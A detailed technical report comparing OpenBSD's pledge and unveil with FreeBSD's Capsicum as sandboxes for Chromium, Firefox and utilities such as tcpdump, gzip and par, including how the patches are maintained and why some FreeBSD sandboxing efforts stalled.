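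The sandbox is self-imposed in that Chromium's own code reads the files and makes the pledge and unveil calls. But for the main, network, audio and video processes, that code applies an allowlist profile. The port's maintainer writes the defaults, and an administrator can change them without rebuilding the browser. An auditor can also examine the files separately from the browser's code.

The renderer's promises and its single visible path, by contrast, are hard-coded, so no file in /etc can change them. The port fixes the limits on the process that handles hostile pages, because that process needs nearly the same access on every computer. It allows local changes to the limits on the processes that handle the user's files and devices.

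An ordinary user normally can't edit files in /etc but can turn the restrictions off when starting the browser. According to the readme, --no-sandbox disables pledge and --disable-unveil disables unveil, and neither switch is recommended except for debugging. In the July 2025 source, --no-sandbox disables both, because the function returns before calling either.

### What happens when a call fails

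The source is strict about unveil and lenient about pledge:

| Problem | What the July 2025 source does |
|---|---|
| It cannot open the list of paths | Logs an error and exits |
| A line has a path but no permissions | Logs an error and exits |
| unveil rejects a path from the list | Logs an error and exits |
| A line names an XDG variable that has no value | Logs an error and skips the line |
| It cannot open the list of promises | Logs an error and continues without pledge |
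| pledge rejects the promises | Logs an error and continues |
| The list of promises is empty | Continues without pledge and logs nothing |

Chromium's check for unveil failures does not cover renderers and other processes that are allowed only /dev/null. The call is unlikely to fail, but if it did, "rpath" would again let those processes read every file the user can read.

A failed pledge also weakens unveil. Chromium never calls unveil with two NULL arguments, so only pledge locks the list of visible paths. If pledge fails in a GPU process, for example, the process keeps running with the intended paths visible but the list unlocked. An attacker who took over the process could then unveil ~/.ssh and read the key.

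OpenBSD removed the "tmppath" promise in March 2026, so pledge calls that include it fail on the new kernel even if the program has not changed. The GPU promises in the July 2025 source and in Nagy's December 2025 copy both include "tmppath". On the new kernel, a browser built from either copy would log the error and run its GPU process without pledge, and the user would probably notice nothing. OpenBSD's developers had fixed the affected ports, so the risk was to people who installed the new kernel but kept an old browser.

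Firefox users did run into this problem. Paul (2026) reported trouble with YouTube to an OpenBSD mailing list in April. Firefox 147 was still passing "tmppath" for the two processes that decode media, and each call failed with "Invalid argument". The log shows the processes shutting down abnormally and Firefox failing to restart them, so the media could not play.

Firefox's behaviour was more annoying but safer. The user lost a feature and reported it, whereas Chromium's code would have kept the feature and dropped the protection. Firefox's promises were also in text files under /etc/firefox, so an administrator could have fixed them by deleting one word. Chromium's GPU promises are compiled into the program, so correcting them requires a new build.

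Chromium's handling may have changed since then. Nagy's (2026) update of the *www/ungoogled-chromium* variant to version 148 in May changed 52 lines of the patch that contains the OpenBSD sandbox.

### The work of sandboxing Firefox

The work such a port takes is better documented for Firefox than for Chromium, because Firefox's developers discussed the changes in Mozilla's public bug tracker. The code that calls pledge and unveil is short. A commit that added unveil (stein, 2019, *Bug 1580271*) put 153 new lines into one source file. By comparison, *taming the fox* (Breuil, 2022) estimated Firefox's own sandbox code at 2,000 lines for macOS, 3,000 for Windows and 10,000 for Linux.

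The hard part was finding out what each process needed. Breuil traced a process with ktrace, turned the system calls he saw into promises and the file names into unveil entries, and repeated this until the process stopped crashing. The bug reports describe the same routine. When Firefox gained a separate process for network sockets, gaston had the code in place but still had to work out at run time which files and system calls the process used (*Sandbox the socket process on OpenBSD with pledge/unveil*). In *enable RDD process on OpenBSD, sandbox it with pledge/unveil*, gaston lists the same two remaining tasks for the media decoding process.

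Tracing finds only what a process does during the trace. Breuil warned about code paths in underlying libraries, such as the Gtk interface toolkit, and his list of bugs includes missing sound and failed downloads. For the download bug, Mozilla's tracker records an error that Firefox could not create the Downloads directory because the path had "missing ancestor components", although the directory existed and the main process had unveiled it with full permissions. Firefox probably also checked the directories above it, which unveil had hidden.

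In principle, a program should open its devices early, keep the descriptors and restrict itself just before its main loop. Breuil could not easily move large parts of Firefox's start-up code to allow this. He instead put the calls that restrict the program where Firefox sets up its sandboxes on other systems, and loaded some libraries beforehand to avoid unveiling them.

A process with a narrower job can be restricted more tightly. The socket process needed only "inet" and "dns" beyond the basic promises that every Firefox process has, and it needed no access to files. At that time Firefox used it only for WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a browser. The main process had 23 promises, more than half of all that exist. Users who wanted to share their screen in a call still had to disable pledge for the main process, because screen sharing used a kind of shared memory that pledge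 did not allow.

"exec" is the most significant of the 23. Firefox's main process starts other programs to open downloaded files, and users have to add those programs to unveil.main themselves. Breuil's examples include a PDF viewer and LibreOffice. Because unveil does not carry over to a program started through execve, the whole file system is visible to LibreOffice even when Firefox starts it. An attacker who controlled the main process might therefore use one of these programs to reach files hidden from Firefox.

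Firefox's lists of paths follow the example of the Chromium port's unveil files, which the developer who proposed the lists cited as a model on Mozilla's tracker. Firefox kept its pledge promises in about:config, the browser's page of advanced settings, but the developer thought this would not work for lists of paths. A reviewer questioned this because Firefox on Linux lets people with unusual systems add paths through such a setting. The developers chose files, and later moved the promises into files too.

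Keeping the list of paths in /etc is also more secure. Firefox stores its settings in the user's profile, which the main process must be able to write to. If the list were there too, an attacker who took over the main process could add ~/.ssh to it and wait for Firefox to restart.

Firefox enabled pledge by default in version 60, in May 2018, and unveil in version 71, in December 2019. Work on newer process types continued until at least version 102, in 2022. Breuil suggested that the developers should perhaps revisit everything at each upgrade.

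### Who maintains the Chromium patches

Breuil's changes are part of Firefox, but the OpenBSD sandbox for Chromium exists only as patches outside Chromium's source tree. Nagy maintains these patches, as well as the changes Chromium needs to build and run on BSD systems at all. When FreeBSD's port moved to version 98 in February 2022, Ladan (2022) recorded in *www/chromium* that it had switched to Nagy's combined patches for OpenBSD and FreeBSD.

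The arrangement is informal. In the code review for a FreeBSD patch to *www/chromium* (arrowd, 2023), a reviewer mentioned a "central *BSD patch repo". arrowd had not heard of it and asked for a link, and the reviewer replied that it was a local repository for their own use.

Each new version of Chromium can break any of the patches. The May 2026 update of the ungoogled variant, from version 147 to 148, changed 410 files, nearly all of them patches. Many of the edits are trivial, such as adding BSD to a list of systems on which a feature is available, but someone has to check them all. In December 2025, Nagy restored several patches that he had accidentally removed in the previous update.

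The port had nevertheless reached version 157 by late 2026. OpenBSD's developers have kept their extensive Chromium patches up to date for years, though they rely heavily on one person. This is evidence against isopenbsdsecu.re's prediction that they could not maintain such patches to large outside programs.

That person also decides which of Chromium's own protections the BSD versions keep. In January 2026, a Chromium developer stopped the file dialog from preselecting its accept button, so that websites couldn't trick users into accepting the dialog by telling them to hold down Enter before it appeared. In March, Nagy reversed the change in both FreeBSD ports because it stopped the Enter key from working in the dialog, and he called the reason for the original change a joke.

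## Capsicum in FreeBSD's own utilities

A renderer in OpenBSD's Chromium port can reach the user's files only through descriptors that other processes pass to it. Capsicum applies the same rule to every kind of resource, including directories and network sockets.

### Entering capability mode

A process enters capability mode by calling cap_enter, which takes no arguments and needs no special privileges. The kernel then sets a flag on the process that no later call can clear. The process's future children inherit the flag, according to FreeBSD's *CAP_ENTER(2)*.

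The flag cuts the process off from global namespaces, the sets of names that all processes on a machine share. File paths are the most familiar example, and Watson and colleagues list ten others, including process IDs, network addresses and the names of shared memory segments. A process in capability mode therefore can't open /etc/passwd, connect to an IP address or signal another process by its ID.

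In capability mode, some system calls still work in a reduced form. A program can use sysctl to read kernel parameters, some of which would reveal the machine's network connections. The 2010 prototype allowed access to about 30 of 3,000 parameters, and FreeBSD now allows about 60 of more than 15,000, according to its current manual page.

Watson and colleagues placed many of the checks deep in the kernel instead of filtering system calls. All path lookups pass through one kernel function, so a single check there covers every call that uses a path, including calls that don't appear to use one. For example, fexecve runs a program from a descriptor, but most program files contain the path of the run-time linker, which loads their libraries, and the kernel has to look up that path too. The prototype avoided this lookup by running the linker directly and passing it the program as a descriptor.

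Under Capsicum, a forbidden operation normally returns an error and the process keeps running, whereas pledge would usually kill it. In *gmid sandbox*, an account of sandboxing one server on several operating systems, Polo considers this both an advantage and a disadvantage, because the program can recover from a harmless mistake but an attacker can also keep trying. If FreeBSD's kern.trap_enotcap setting is enabled, the process also receives a signal, which helps developers find these errors.

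### Limiting what a descriptor can do

Capability mode stops a process from acquiring new resources, and the call cap_rights_limit restricts those it already has. The example in FreeBSD's *CAP_RIGHTS_LIMIT(2)* opens /tmp/foo for reading and writing, then limits the descriptor to the CAP_READ right, so reading still works but writing fails. A process can reduce a descriptor's rights further but can never add to them.

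Directories work the same way. The call openat takes a directory descriptor and a path relative to that directory, and in capability mode it can reach only files beneath the directory. With a descriptor for /lib, a process can open "libc.so.7" but not "/etc/passwd" or "../etc/passwd". The prototype refused every path containing "..", even one that would have stayed inside the directory. Watson and colleagues had found that two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise escape by rearranging directories during a lookup.

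According to FreeBSD's *RIGHTS(4)*, a file opened through a directory descriptor inherits that descriptor's rights. A program can therefore make a whole directory tree read-only for a sandbox by limiting one descriptor.

### An example with one input and one output directory

Suppose a program converts a file and writes the result to a directory. Without error checks, it could restrict itself like this:

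```c
int in  = open("/home/ana/in.dat", O_RDONLY);
int out = open("/home/ana/out", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
cap_rights_t r;

cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_READ);
cap_rights_limit(in, &r);
cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_LOOKUP, CAP_CREATE, CAP_WRITE, CAP_SEEK);
cap_rights_limit(out, &r);

cap_enter();

openat(out, "result.txt", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT, 0600);    /* succeeds */
openat(out, "../notes.txt", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT, 0600);  /* fails */
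open("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY);            /* fails */
```

Creating result.txt succeeds because the path stays beneath the output directory and the directory's descriptor has the rights the call needs. CAP_LOOKUP lets the program look up paths starting from the directory, CAP_CREATE lets it create files and CAP_WRITE lets it write to them. The program also needs CAP_SEEK because it doesn't open the file in append mode. The new descriptor inherits these rights, so the program can't read result.txt back.

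Opening notes.txt fails because ".." leads out of the directory, although the call uses the same descriptor and flags. Opening Ana's SSH key fails with ECAPMODE because the call uses an absolute path, which has no meaning in capability mode. Ana's account has permission to read the key, but the kernel rejects the call before checking the file's permissions.

If the program dropped CAP_SEEK and opened its output files for appending, it could add to existing files but not overwrite them. FreeBSD's auditdistd, which collects security logs from other machines, has this kind of access. According to Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum for FreeBSD*, the process that receives the logs can create files in one directory and append to them, but cannot read or change stored records. unveil cannot restrict a program this way, because its "c" permission covers both creating and removing files, and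 its "w" permission allows overwriting.

### Casper

Some programs need resources they can't identify in advance. A common case is looking up a host name. A program normally does this by sending UDP packets to a name server, but capability mode forbids sending packets to arbitrary destinations, as FreeBSD's *CASPERD(8)* (2013) explains. Casper has another process do the lookup instead.

Freeland (2025), in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, a BSDCan talk, describes how a sandboxed program can use Casper for networking. Before entering capability mode, the program calls cap_init to get a channel to Casper, opens a second channel to the "system.net" service, and closes the first so that it can't open more services. After cap_enter, it calls cap_getaddrinfo instead of getaddrinfo. The library sends the host name over the channel to a helper process outside the sandbox, which looks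 it up and sends back the answer. To bind a socket to an address, the program sends the socket's descriptor to the helper, which binds the socket and returns the descriptor.

FreeBSD's *LIBCASPER(3)* lists eight services, including host lookups, user and group databases, kernel parameters and the system log. One of them, "system.fileargs", opens files named on the command line. FreeBSD Wiki's *Capsicum technologies* explains that programs with many file arguments are harder to sandbox because nobody wants to open all the files before starting. With this service, a program like cat could open the files one at a time from inside the sandbox. If a malicious file took control of cat, the attacker could open only the other files named on the command line, whereas an attacker who controlled OpenBSD's cat could still open the user's SSH key.

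A Casper channel can also grant too much access. An unrestricted "system.net" channel would let a hijacked program connect anywhere through the helper. Most services therefore let the program set limits before it handles untrusted data. Freeland's example allows only one operation, looking up the IPv4 address of freebsd.org for port 80. The helper's code has to enforce these limits, so a bug in the helper can allow access that the kernel would not block.

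### Converting tcpdump, dhclient and gzip

Watson and colleagues tested the design on three utilities with different structures.

| Program | Structure before the change | Lines added | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | One process | 2, or about 10 with limits on descriptors | None noticeable |
| dhclient | Already split into privileged and unprivileged processes | 2 | None noticeable |
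| gzip | One process | 409, about 16% of the program | 2.37 ms each time it starts |

tcpdump captures network packets and prints them as text. It opens its capture device at the start and then processes packets in a loop, so the developers only had to call cap_enter and check for an error just before the loop. The code that parses packets, which had a long history of security bugs, then ran without access to the file system.

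In capability mode, tcpdump still held an unrestricted descriptor for the user's terminal, through which an attacker could have read key presses. Six more lines of code limited standard input, output and error to what tcpdump needed. tcpdump also could no longer turn IP addresses into host names, because the C library reads its name server settings only when a program first looks up a name, and by then tcpdump was already in capability mode. Watson and colleagues switched to a resolver that passes the queries to a local daemon.

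This problem affected the version FreeBSD released. According to FreeBSD's *Sandbox tcpdump(8) using Capsicum's capability mode and capabilities*, tcpdump at first entered the sandbox only if the user passed `-n`, which turns off name lookups, and avoided two other options. The developer released it this way because people often use `-n` for speed. Casper's lookup service later removed the need for `-n`. The released version also restricted the capture device more tightly, allowing only reads and the control command that fetches statistics.

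dhclient requests an IP address from the local network. It came from OpenBSD with its work already divided between a privileged process and one confined by chroot and a separate user account. Two lines put the confined process into capability mode, which closed off the process IDs and kernel parameters that chroot leaves exposed. But when Watson and colleagues listed the process's descriptors, they found that it could still write arbitrary messages to the system log, change the file of address leases and use a raw network socket in many ways. cap_enter takes away none of the descriptors a process already holds, so a developer has to check each one. FreeBSD's developers later did this for dhclient. The Cambridge page reports that the process can overwrite the lease file but not read it, and can no longer send UDP packets to arbitrary destinations.

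gzip was harder, because it opens files by name throughout its run and also contains the risky compression code. Watson and colleagues left the main program unrestricted and moved three functions, for compressing, decompressing and handling the bzip2 format, into a sandboxed process. For each job, the main program opens the input and output and passes both descriptors to the sandbox, limited to reading, writing and seeking. Most of the 409 lines package these requests and unpack the replies.

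At first the sandboxed gzip ran faster than the original because it used the wrong compression algorithm. The main program kept the compression level in a global variable and never sent it to the sandbox. The compiler couldn't detect the mistake because the variable existed in both processes. Splitting a working program into separate processes can introduce bugs like this.

The 2.37 milliseconds were spent starting the second process and did not grow with the size of the file. With random data, the two versions were within 5% of each other at about 512 kilobytes. Calling cap_enter took 1.2 microseconds, and restricting a descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation on it. Splitting a program takes far more code and time than entering capability mode. These timings come from a 1.86 GHz server running a 2010 prototype, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute values.

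The compression tool xz uses Capsicum without splitting into separate processes. It enters capability mode only in certain cases, chiefly when it writes to standard output, and otherwise runs unrestricted. According to the commit message, this approach is less than optimal but much easier than a full solution, and it has practically no effect on speed.

### par in 2025

A small program that reads one stream and writes another may need no redesign to use Capsicum. According to FreshPorts' *par*, par reformats paragraphs of text for email. In *textproc/par*, markm (2025) added Capsicum to FreeBSD's par package in August 2025, on the grounds that par is complicated software that processes arbitrary input. FreeBSD's *patch-par.c* adds only eight lines, two of them blank. They include two header files and call cap_enter at the start of main, before par reads any text. If the call fails, par stops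 with an error message, unless the error is ENOSYS, which means that the kernel was built without capability mode. In that case par continues unrestricted.

Once in capability mode, par can use only the descriptors that its parent process gave it. The patch doesn't limit the rights on those descriptors, so par keeps whatever terminal access it inherited.

par sets its locale, which determines how it interprets characters, immediately after entering the sandbox. If the C library needs to open a locale file at that point, the attempt will fail, and par may then mishandle accented letters without reporting an error. xz's developers anticipated this and tried to load the locale files before calling cap_enter, though they warned that similar problems might remain. A developer adding Capsicum therefore has to know what the program's libraries do, as well as what the program itself does.

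### Promises and descriptors

Unlike a Capsicum descriptor, which covers one object, a pledge promise covers a whole class of operations. In *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques*, Anderson argued that this makes promises like "wpath" nearly meaningless for complex applications, since a program that needs to write to one private file can then write to all of them. Anderson helped design Capsicum and wrote the paper before unveil existed. For files, unveil resolves much of this problem, but OpenBSD has no similar call for network addresses, so "inet" still covers the whole internet.

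Anderson also objected to checking paths at all. He described a path as a list of instructions for finding a file, which another process can change between the check and the lookup. This is a strong argument against systrace, which compared the text of paths, but a weaker one against unveil, because OpenBSD's kernel records the unveiled directories themselves and applies the limits during the lookup.

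Freeland calls groups of operations such as pledge's promises "privilege silos", because a program that needs one operation in a group has to take all the others too. For example, a daemon that sends signals to other processes needs pledge's "proc" promise, which also lets it create processes. Under Capsicum, the developer could write a Casper service that sends only the permitted signals, but that means creating a new service with its own protocol and limits instead of adding one word to a pledge call. Freeland also acknowledges that Casper's services are themselves rather like silos until a program limits them.

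The two systems differ most sharply in how they handle directories. According to OpenBSD's manual page, processes using the "sendfd" and "recvfd" promises may not pass descriptors that refer to directories. The page gives no reason, but on an ordinary Unix system a process in a chroot can escape it using a directory descriptor from outside, because openat can follow ".." upwards. Capsicum prevents this, so a process can safely pass a directory descriptor to a sandbox and let it open the files beneath that directory.

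Suppose an unrestricted process wants a sandboxed helper to search a project with 10,000 files. Under Capsicum, the process can pass the helper one directory descriptor with read-only rights, even after the helper has started. Under pledge, the process would have to open and pass each file separately, or the helper would have to keep "rpath" and unveil the project directory before locking its list of paths. Unveil works well if the helper knows the directory at the start, but not if a long-running helper receives a different project for each request, unless a new process handles each one.

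Pledge is sometimes stricter than Capsicum. A process that has pledged only "stdio" cannot fork, but a process in capability mode can. Its children remain in the sandbox. Alhindi and Hallett also found cases in which pledge's features produced a tighter sandbox than Capsicum or seccomp.

Roy Marples adapted dhcpcd, a network configuration program, to both Capsicum and pledge. In *Capsicum vs Pledge in a Network Management Tool ... Part 2*, Marples (2020) wrote that he would trust a program using Capsicum more. He reasoned that capability mode is either on or off, which shows what the process can do, whereas a pledged process might still be allowed to do almost everything. The dhclient case weakens this argument, because a process in capability mode can still hold powerful descriptors, and a user has to inspect them to know what it can do.

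Each system also blocked something dhcpcd needed. pledge prevented it from changing the filter on a packet-capture device, and capability mode prevented it from sending packets from an unconnected socket. Marples left the processes that did this work outside the sandbox that blocked them, confined by chroot and an unprivileged account. He later concluded in *capsicum vs pledge final thoughts* that pledge is much easier to use and Capsicum limits each resource more tightly, but that neither replaces good design.

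### The work of restructuring

With pledge, a developer can start with a long list of promises and shorten it over several releases. Capability mode has no intermediate setting, so everything the program does after cap_enter has to work through descriptors, or the program loses a feature. Marples thought this explained Capsicum's reputation for difficulty. In his view the total work is about the same, but with Capsicum a developer must do all of it before the program runs.

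Freeland describes several ways to adapt a program to capability mode. A program with predictable needs can open everything before it enters capability mode, and one that needs many files from a known directory can keep a descriptor for that directory. A larger program can move its dangerous code into a child process that enters capability mode and returns results through a pipe. Casper handles many of the remaining cases, but cap_init has to run before the program starts any additional threads, so the developer must plan for it early.

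The child-process method can also leave secrets in the sandbox, because fork gives the child a copy of its parent's memory, including any loaded passwords or keys. Entering capability mode does not erase them. FreeBSD's manual page recommends starting a fresh program with fexecve to leave such data behind, and the library in the 2010 prototype did this automatically.

Tools can find some of the mistakes. Freeland shows how adding two function calls makes FreeBSD's tracer, ktrace, record every operation that breaks Capsicum's rules. A typical line shows that an operation required CAP_WRITE but the descriptor had only CAP_READ. Like Breuil's tracing for Firefox, this method covers only what the program does during the test.

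Watson and colleagues called programmability the largest problem with Capsicum and with other ways of dividing programs by privilege. Dividing a program turns ordinary function calls into messages between processes, which are harder to write and debug. Their Chromium conversion took only about 100 lines of code because Google had already divided the browser.

Adoption of Capsicum outside the base system has been low. In 2023, Alhindi and Hallett found direct use of Capsicum in 43 of 30,763 FreeBSD packages, or 0.14%, and of pledge in 111 of 7,700 OpenBSD packages, or 1.4%. OpenBSD's stronger focus on security may explain part of the difference, but the difference is also consistent with restructuring putting developers off.

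A program that already has a suitable structure can use the same design on both systems. Got, a version-control program, reads repository data in small helper programs, which on OpenBSD pledge only "stdio recvfd". The helpers receive every file as a descriptor, so adding cap_enter to them on FreeBSD was "dead-easy", according to Weisgerber in *devel/got*. The main process stayed outside the sandbox because it has to start the helpers with exec. On OpenBSD such a process can keep the "exec" promise and give up others, but capability mode has no equivalent.

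## Chromium on FreeBSD

Like Got, Chromium was already well suited to Capsicum because it had separate processes for risky work and code for passing descriptors between them. In 2010 Watson and colleagues used that structure to put Chromium's renderers into capability mode. The FreeBSD port never adopted their prototype, so their result doesn't describe the browser that FreeBSD users install. Another developer proposed a Capsicum patch in 2023, but copies of the port's sandbox code from 2025 don't contain it either.

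### The 2010 prototype

FreeBSD's port of Chromium had no sandbox when Watson and colleagues began, but Google's developers had already done much of the work for other systems. Renderers could load fonts from descriptors passed by another process and return finished pages through shared memory, and Chromium already had code for exchanging messages between processes.

The main obstacle was shared memory. The FreeBSD port used System V shared memory, in which processes find a segment by a number that is valid across the whole machine. Capability mode blocks this, as it blocks every other global namespace. The Mac OS X port used POSIX shared memory, which a process reaches through a descriptor. Capability mode allows this if the segment has no name, so Watson and colleagues switched the FreeBSD port to the Mac port's shared memory code.

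They then added about 100 lines of code to limit the rights on the renderer's descriptors and call cap_enter. The renderer needed descriptors for standard input, output and error, the random number device, font files and Chromium's own data files. Once in capability mode, it could use these and its channel to the browser process, but could not open the user's SSH key or connect to a server.

The browser process kept all of the user's authority, so an attacker who took it over could still read the key. OpenBSD's port restricts that process too, so its users have to copy an attachment into a permitted directory before uploading it. Watson and colleagues suggested a file dialog that would avoid this copying. It would run outside the sandbox with the user's full authority and pass in only the file the user picks. They called it a powerbox and left it for future research.

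The University of Cambridge's *Chromium-Capsicum README* describes the code as a research prototype to be used with caution. Chromium creates renderers by forking a process called the zygote, and some of the zygote's descriptors leaked into the renderers, leaving holes in the sandbox. The developers also wanted the zygote to enter capability mode, but its code still managed child processes by process ID. They had disabled shared memory between Chromium and the X11 display server because X11 did not support POSIX shared memory segments.

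According to FreeBSD Wiki's *Chromium + Capsicum*, users who wanted to try the prototype had to install FreeBSD 8.0, replace its kernel and base system with an experimental branch, and build a modified copy of Chromium. They could then run `procstat -as` and look for Chromium processes marked "C", the flag for capability mode.

### What the line counts measure

Watson and colleagues compared the size of Chromium's sandbox code under six mechanisms. They also described what each of the other five left within reach of a hijacked renderer:

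| Mechanism | Lines | What a renderer could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access control lists | 22,350 | Files on FAT-formatted USB sticks, and possibly any internet server |
| Linux chroot | 605 | The network and System V shared memory |
| Mac OS X Seatbelt | 560 | Font directories and other broad rights |
| Linux SELinux | 200 | Every file in /etc, the terminal and other sandboxes |
| Linux seccomp | 11,301 | Any file, for reading |
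| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | Whatever its descriptors allowed |

The two largest counts come from systems that let a sandboxed process do very little directly. Most of the Windows code forwards system calls to a trusted process, which checks them and carries them out. Because seccomp did not yet have filters, Chromium ran a trusted thread alongside the restricted one, rewrote parts of the C library to send system calls to the trusted thread, and used over a thousand lines of handwritten assembly. A renderer under Capsicum needs no such forwarding because it can use its descriptors directly, and the table is good evidence of this advantage.

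The line counts are weaker evidence about the total work. The Capsicum figure leaves out the kernel changes and the code for passing messages and descriptors that Google had already written for other systems. Watson and colleagues acknowledged that the conversion would not have been possible without that existing code. The counts also mix program code with policy files and cover different amounts of the browser. The Mac version had three policies for different components, while the Capsicum prototype restricted only renderers and still had unfinished tasks.

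A low line count also does not mean a sandbox is tight. The SELinux policy was only 200 lines long partly because it put all the sandboxes in one shared domain, where they could interfere with each other. In 2010, Chromium did not consistently give each website its own process, so even a perfect renderer sandbox would have left some attacks open. If two sites shared a renderer, capability mode could not protect one from the other.

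According to the University of Cambridge project page, the Capsicum version is more effective and easier to implement than the sandboxes it replaced. Both claims are plausible for the 2010 code. But the table gives only the number of lines needed to sandbox one version of Chromium. It leaves out the work of updating that code for the new versions Google releases every few weeks.

### Why the prototype did not ship

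FreeBSD 9.0 included experimental kernel support for Capsicum, so by 2012 Chromium no longer depended on a research kernel, but the port still had no sandbox. In November 2012, Ladan removed a call that crashed debug builds at start-up, explaining that "The renderer sandbox is unused" (*svn commit*, 2012).

In July 2016 someone on FreeBSD's Chromium mailing list asked how much of the browser's sandboxing worked. In *Chromium sandboxing on FreeBSD*, Daroussin (2016) replied that Google had sponsored Capsicum's development to sandbox Chromium, but that Chromium's developers had accepted almost none of FreeBSD's patches. The port carried 395 of them by then. Neither Chromium nor the port included the Capsicum changes. Daroussin blamed the Chrome team, which he considered unfriendly to any project other than Linux, Windows or Mac OS.

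Daroussin no longer worked on Chromium, and he said that the people who did would know better. His account explains why the Capsicum code wasn't in Chromium, but it doesn't fully explain why a port with 395 patches couldn't carry another hundred lines. The likely reason is that somebody would have had to finish the prototype and then repair it after each release, and the port's maintainers already had hundreds of patches to repair. Part of the code would also have needed rewriting, because the prototype's kernel restricted a descriptor by wrapping it in a new one with cap_new, while FreeBSD's current interface uses cap_rights_limit.

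Google's involvement evidently did not help much. The company sponsored the research, and two of the paper's four authors worked for Google UK, but the team that decided what went into Chromium had no FreeBSD version to support.

### The patch of January 2023

By 2023, FreeBSD's port had switched to the patches that Nagy maintains for both BSD systems, which included separate sandbox files for OpenBSD and FreeBSD. In *[Bug 269234] www/chromium*, sigsys (2023) proposed a patch that corrected some mix-ups between the two sets and added "rudimentary Capsicum support" for renderers.

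The patch put renderers into capability mode and limited the rights on standard input, output and error, because these might be connected to a terminal. It did not limit the rights on the renderer's other descriptors. sigsys admitted not knowing which descriptors a renderer might receive or how dangerous their device-control operations could be, but reported that the patch seemed to work and "should be better than nothing".

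That assessment was fair, because a renderer in capability mode with a few overly powerful descriptors is much more restricted than one that can open any of the user's files. Watson and colleagues had to inventory the descriptors for dhclient, but they left the same work unfinished for Chromium.

On 6 February sigsys posted a second version of the patch, after finding that some of the utility processes could also run in capability mode. The patch was two weeks old when sigsys had to update it for Chromium 110, in a third version posted on 12 February.

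The port's official maintainer is a mailing list, so no individual was responsible for replying. The automatic request in FreeBSD's *maintainer-feedback requested* (2023) went to "freebsd-chromium (Nobody)". FreeBSD's *February 2023 Archives by date* (2023) lists the two updates from sigsys and no other message about the bug.

### The sandbox file in the FreeBSD ports

Later copies of the code show that the patch was not adopted. FreeBSD's ports collection contains several programs built on Chromium, each with its own copy of the BSD patches. One is Qt WebEngine, a component for displaying web pages inside other applications. Its sandbox header from December 2023 still had the OpenBSD label that sigsys had tried to correct. It also still declared the functions SetPledge and SetUnveil, although FreeBSD has neither pledge nor unveil. Qt WebEngine follows Chromium's releases with a delay, so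 this copy alone would not be enough to show that the patch was left out.

Chromium's call to cap_enter would have to be in the file sandbox_freebsd.cc. FreeBSD's port of Electron 37, a framework for desktop applications, has a copy dated February 2025. This copy creates a cache directory named "chromium", which suggests that it was taken unchanged from the Chromium port. FreeBSD's port of Iridium, another browser based on Chromium, has a copy dated September 2025. The two copies are nearly identical, and neither calls cap_enter. Both follow the same steps as OpenBSD's version but return at the point where OpenBSD's calls unveil and pledge. The FreeBSD file still contains a comment about unveil.

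On FreeBSD, the main process still creates its directories and a renderer still loads its fonts in advance. These steps let a process keep working on OpenBSD after it loses access to the file system, but they have no security benefit on FreeBSD, where the process never loses that access.

The only restriction in the file is the limit on data memory. According to a comment in the source, some attacks need to allocate large amounts of memory, so a limit can make them harder. The limit doesn't control which files a process opens or which servers it contacts. An attacker who takes over a renderer in one of these builds can use it to open the user's SSH key by name, connect to a server and send the key, without help from the browser process.

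The Chromium port may have changed since September 2025. In May 2026, Nagy's (2026) update of *www/ungoogled-chromium* to version 148 changed the OpenBSD sandbox file but not the FreeBSD one. FreshPorts' *chromium* shows the main port at version 154 on 26 September 2026, with the mailing list still named as its maintainer. Anyone with the browser installed can use the procstat command from the 2010 instructions to check whether a renderer is in capability mode, which the "C" flag should still indicate.

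### The attempt to sandbox Firefox

Firefox has no finished Capsicum sandbox either, although a developer named val came fairly close. During the development of Firefox 74, which came out in early 2020, val posted an unfinished patch to Mozilla's bug tracker in *Implement sandboxing on FreeBSD with Capsicum*. The patch put Firefox's content processes, the equivalent of Chromium's renderers, into capability mode.

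Firefox and its libraries open files by path in many places, and these calls all fail in capability mode. val avoided changing each call by using LD_PRELOAD, a setting that makes the system load a chosen library ahead of the others. val's library replaced standard functions such as open with versions that looked for a suitable directory among the descriptors the process already held, then opened the file relative to that directory. The libpreopen library already did part of this, but it didn't handle symbolic links or several of the functions Firefox uses, so val wrote a new one.

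Accelerated graphics and sound worked early on. The most puzzling failure was that content processes could not read the security information attached to web connections. val disabled the failing check and asked for help, then traced the cause with a debug build. Reading the information required a random number generator, which required Mozilla's cryptography library, NSS. NSS could not start because it loads parts of itself by path and opens the device /dev/urandom. FreeBSD has a system call that supplies random numbers without opening anything, but NSS did not use it. The same problem broke the cryptographic functions that Firefox provides to web pages. val fixed both by loading more files in advance.

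Other failures also came from code that assumed it had the user's full access:

- The image cache asked for the computer's memory size through sysctl, and val's replacement for that call did not work.
- If the sound server PulseAudio wasn't running, its client library tried to start it from the content process, which a sandboxed process cannot do.
- After val moved the patch to a newer version of Firefox, starting PulseAudio worked, but Firefox could no longer find the directory containing its own program files.

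Each of these problems has a fix, but they come from libraries, some of which Firefox's developers don't control, and any update can add another. Breuil ran into similar problems when he sandboxed Firefox on OpenBSD. He could add a path or a promise to a list, whereas val had to open the resource in advance or intercept the call.

When another developer later asked whether the work was abandoned, val replied "Sort of". By then val had concluded that intercepting library calls was the wrong approach and that FreeBSD should change capability mode first. A sandboxed process could then keep using ordinary paths, but the kernel would look them up within a directory the process had been given. A commenter suggested bringing pledge and unveil to FreeBSD so that Firefox could reuse its OpenBSD sandbox, and a project to bring them over already existed. Mozilla's bug is still open, with the lowest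 priority and no assignee.

### Who keeps a sandbox working

OpenBSD's Chromium sandbox shipped because Nagy updates it for each release. No one does the same for FreeBSD, although Capsicum seemed to need less work. The 2010 Capsicum conversion took about 100 lines, while OpenBSD's sandbox file is about 400 lines long and depends on several configuration files. Between February 2023, when sigsys updated the FreeBSD patch, and September 2026, Chromium went through 44 major versions, and any of them could have given renderers a new descriptor or a new library that expects to open files.

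Having code accepted into the original project reduces this work. Mozilla accepted the OpenBSD sandbox for Firefox, so its developers could see the sandbox code when they changed the browser. But acceptance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sandbox to succeed. Chromium's OpenBSD sandbox has survived for years as an outside patch, and val's Firefox patch stalled even though Mozilla had already accepted OpenBSD's. Both successful OpenBSD sandboxes had someone who kept working on the code.

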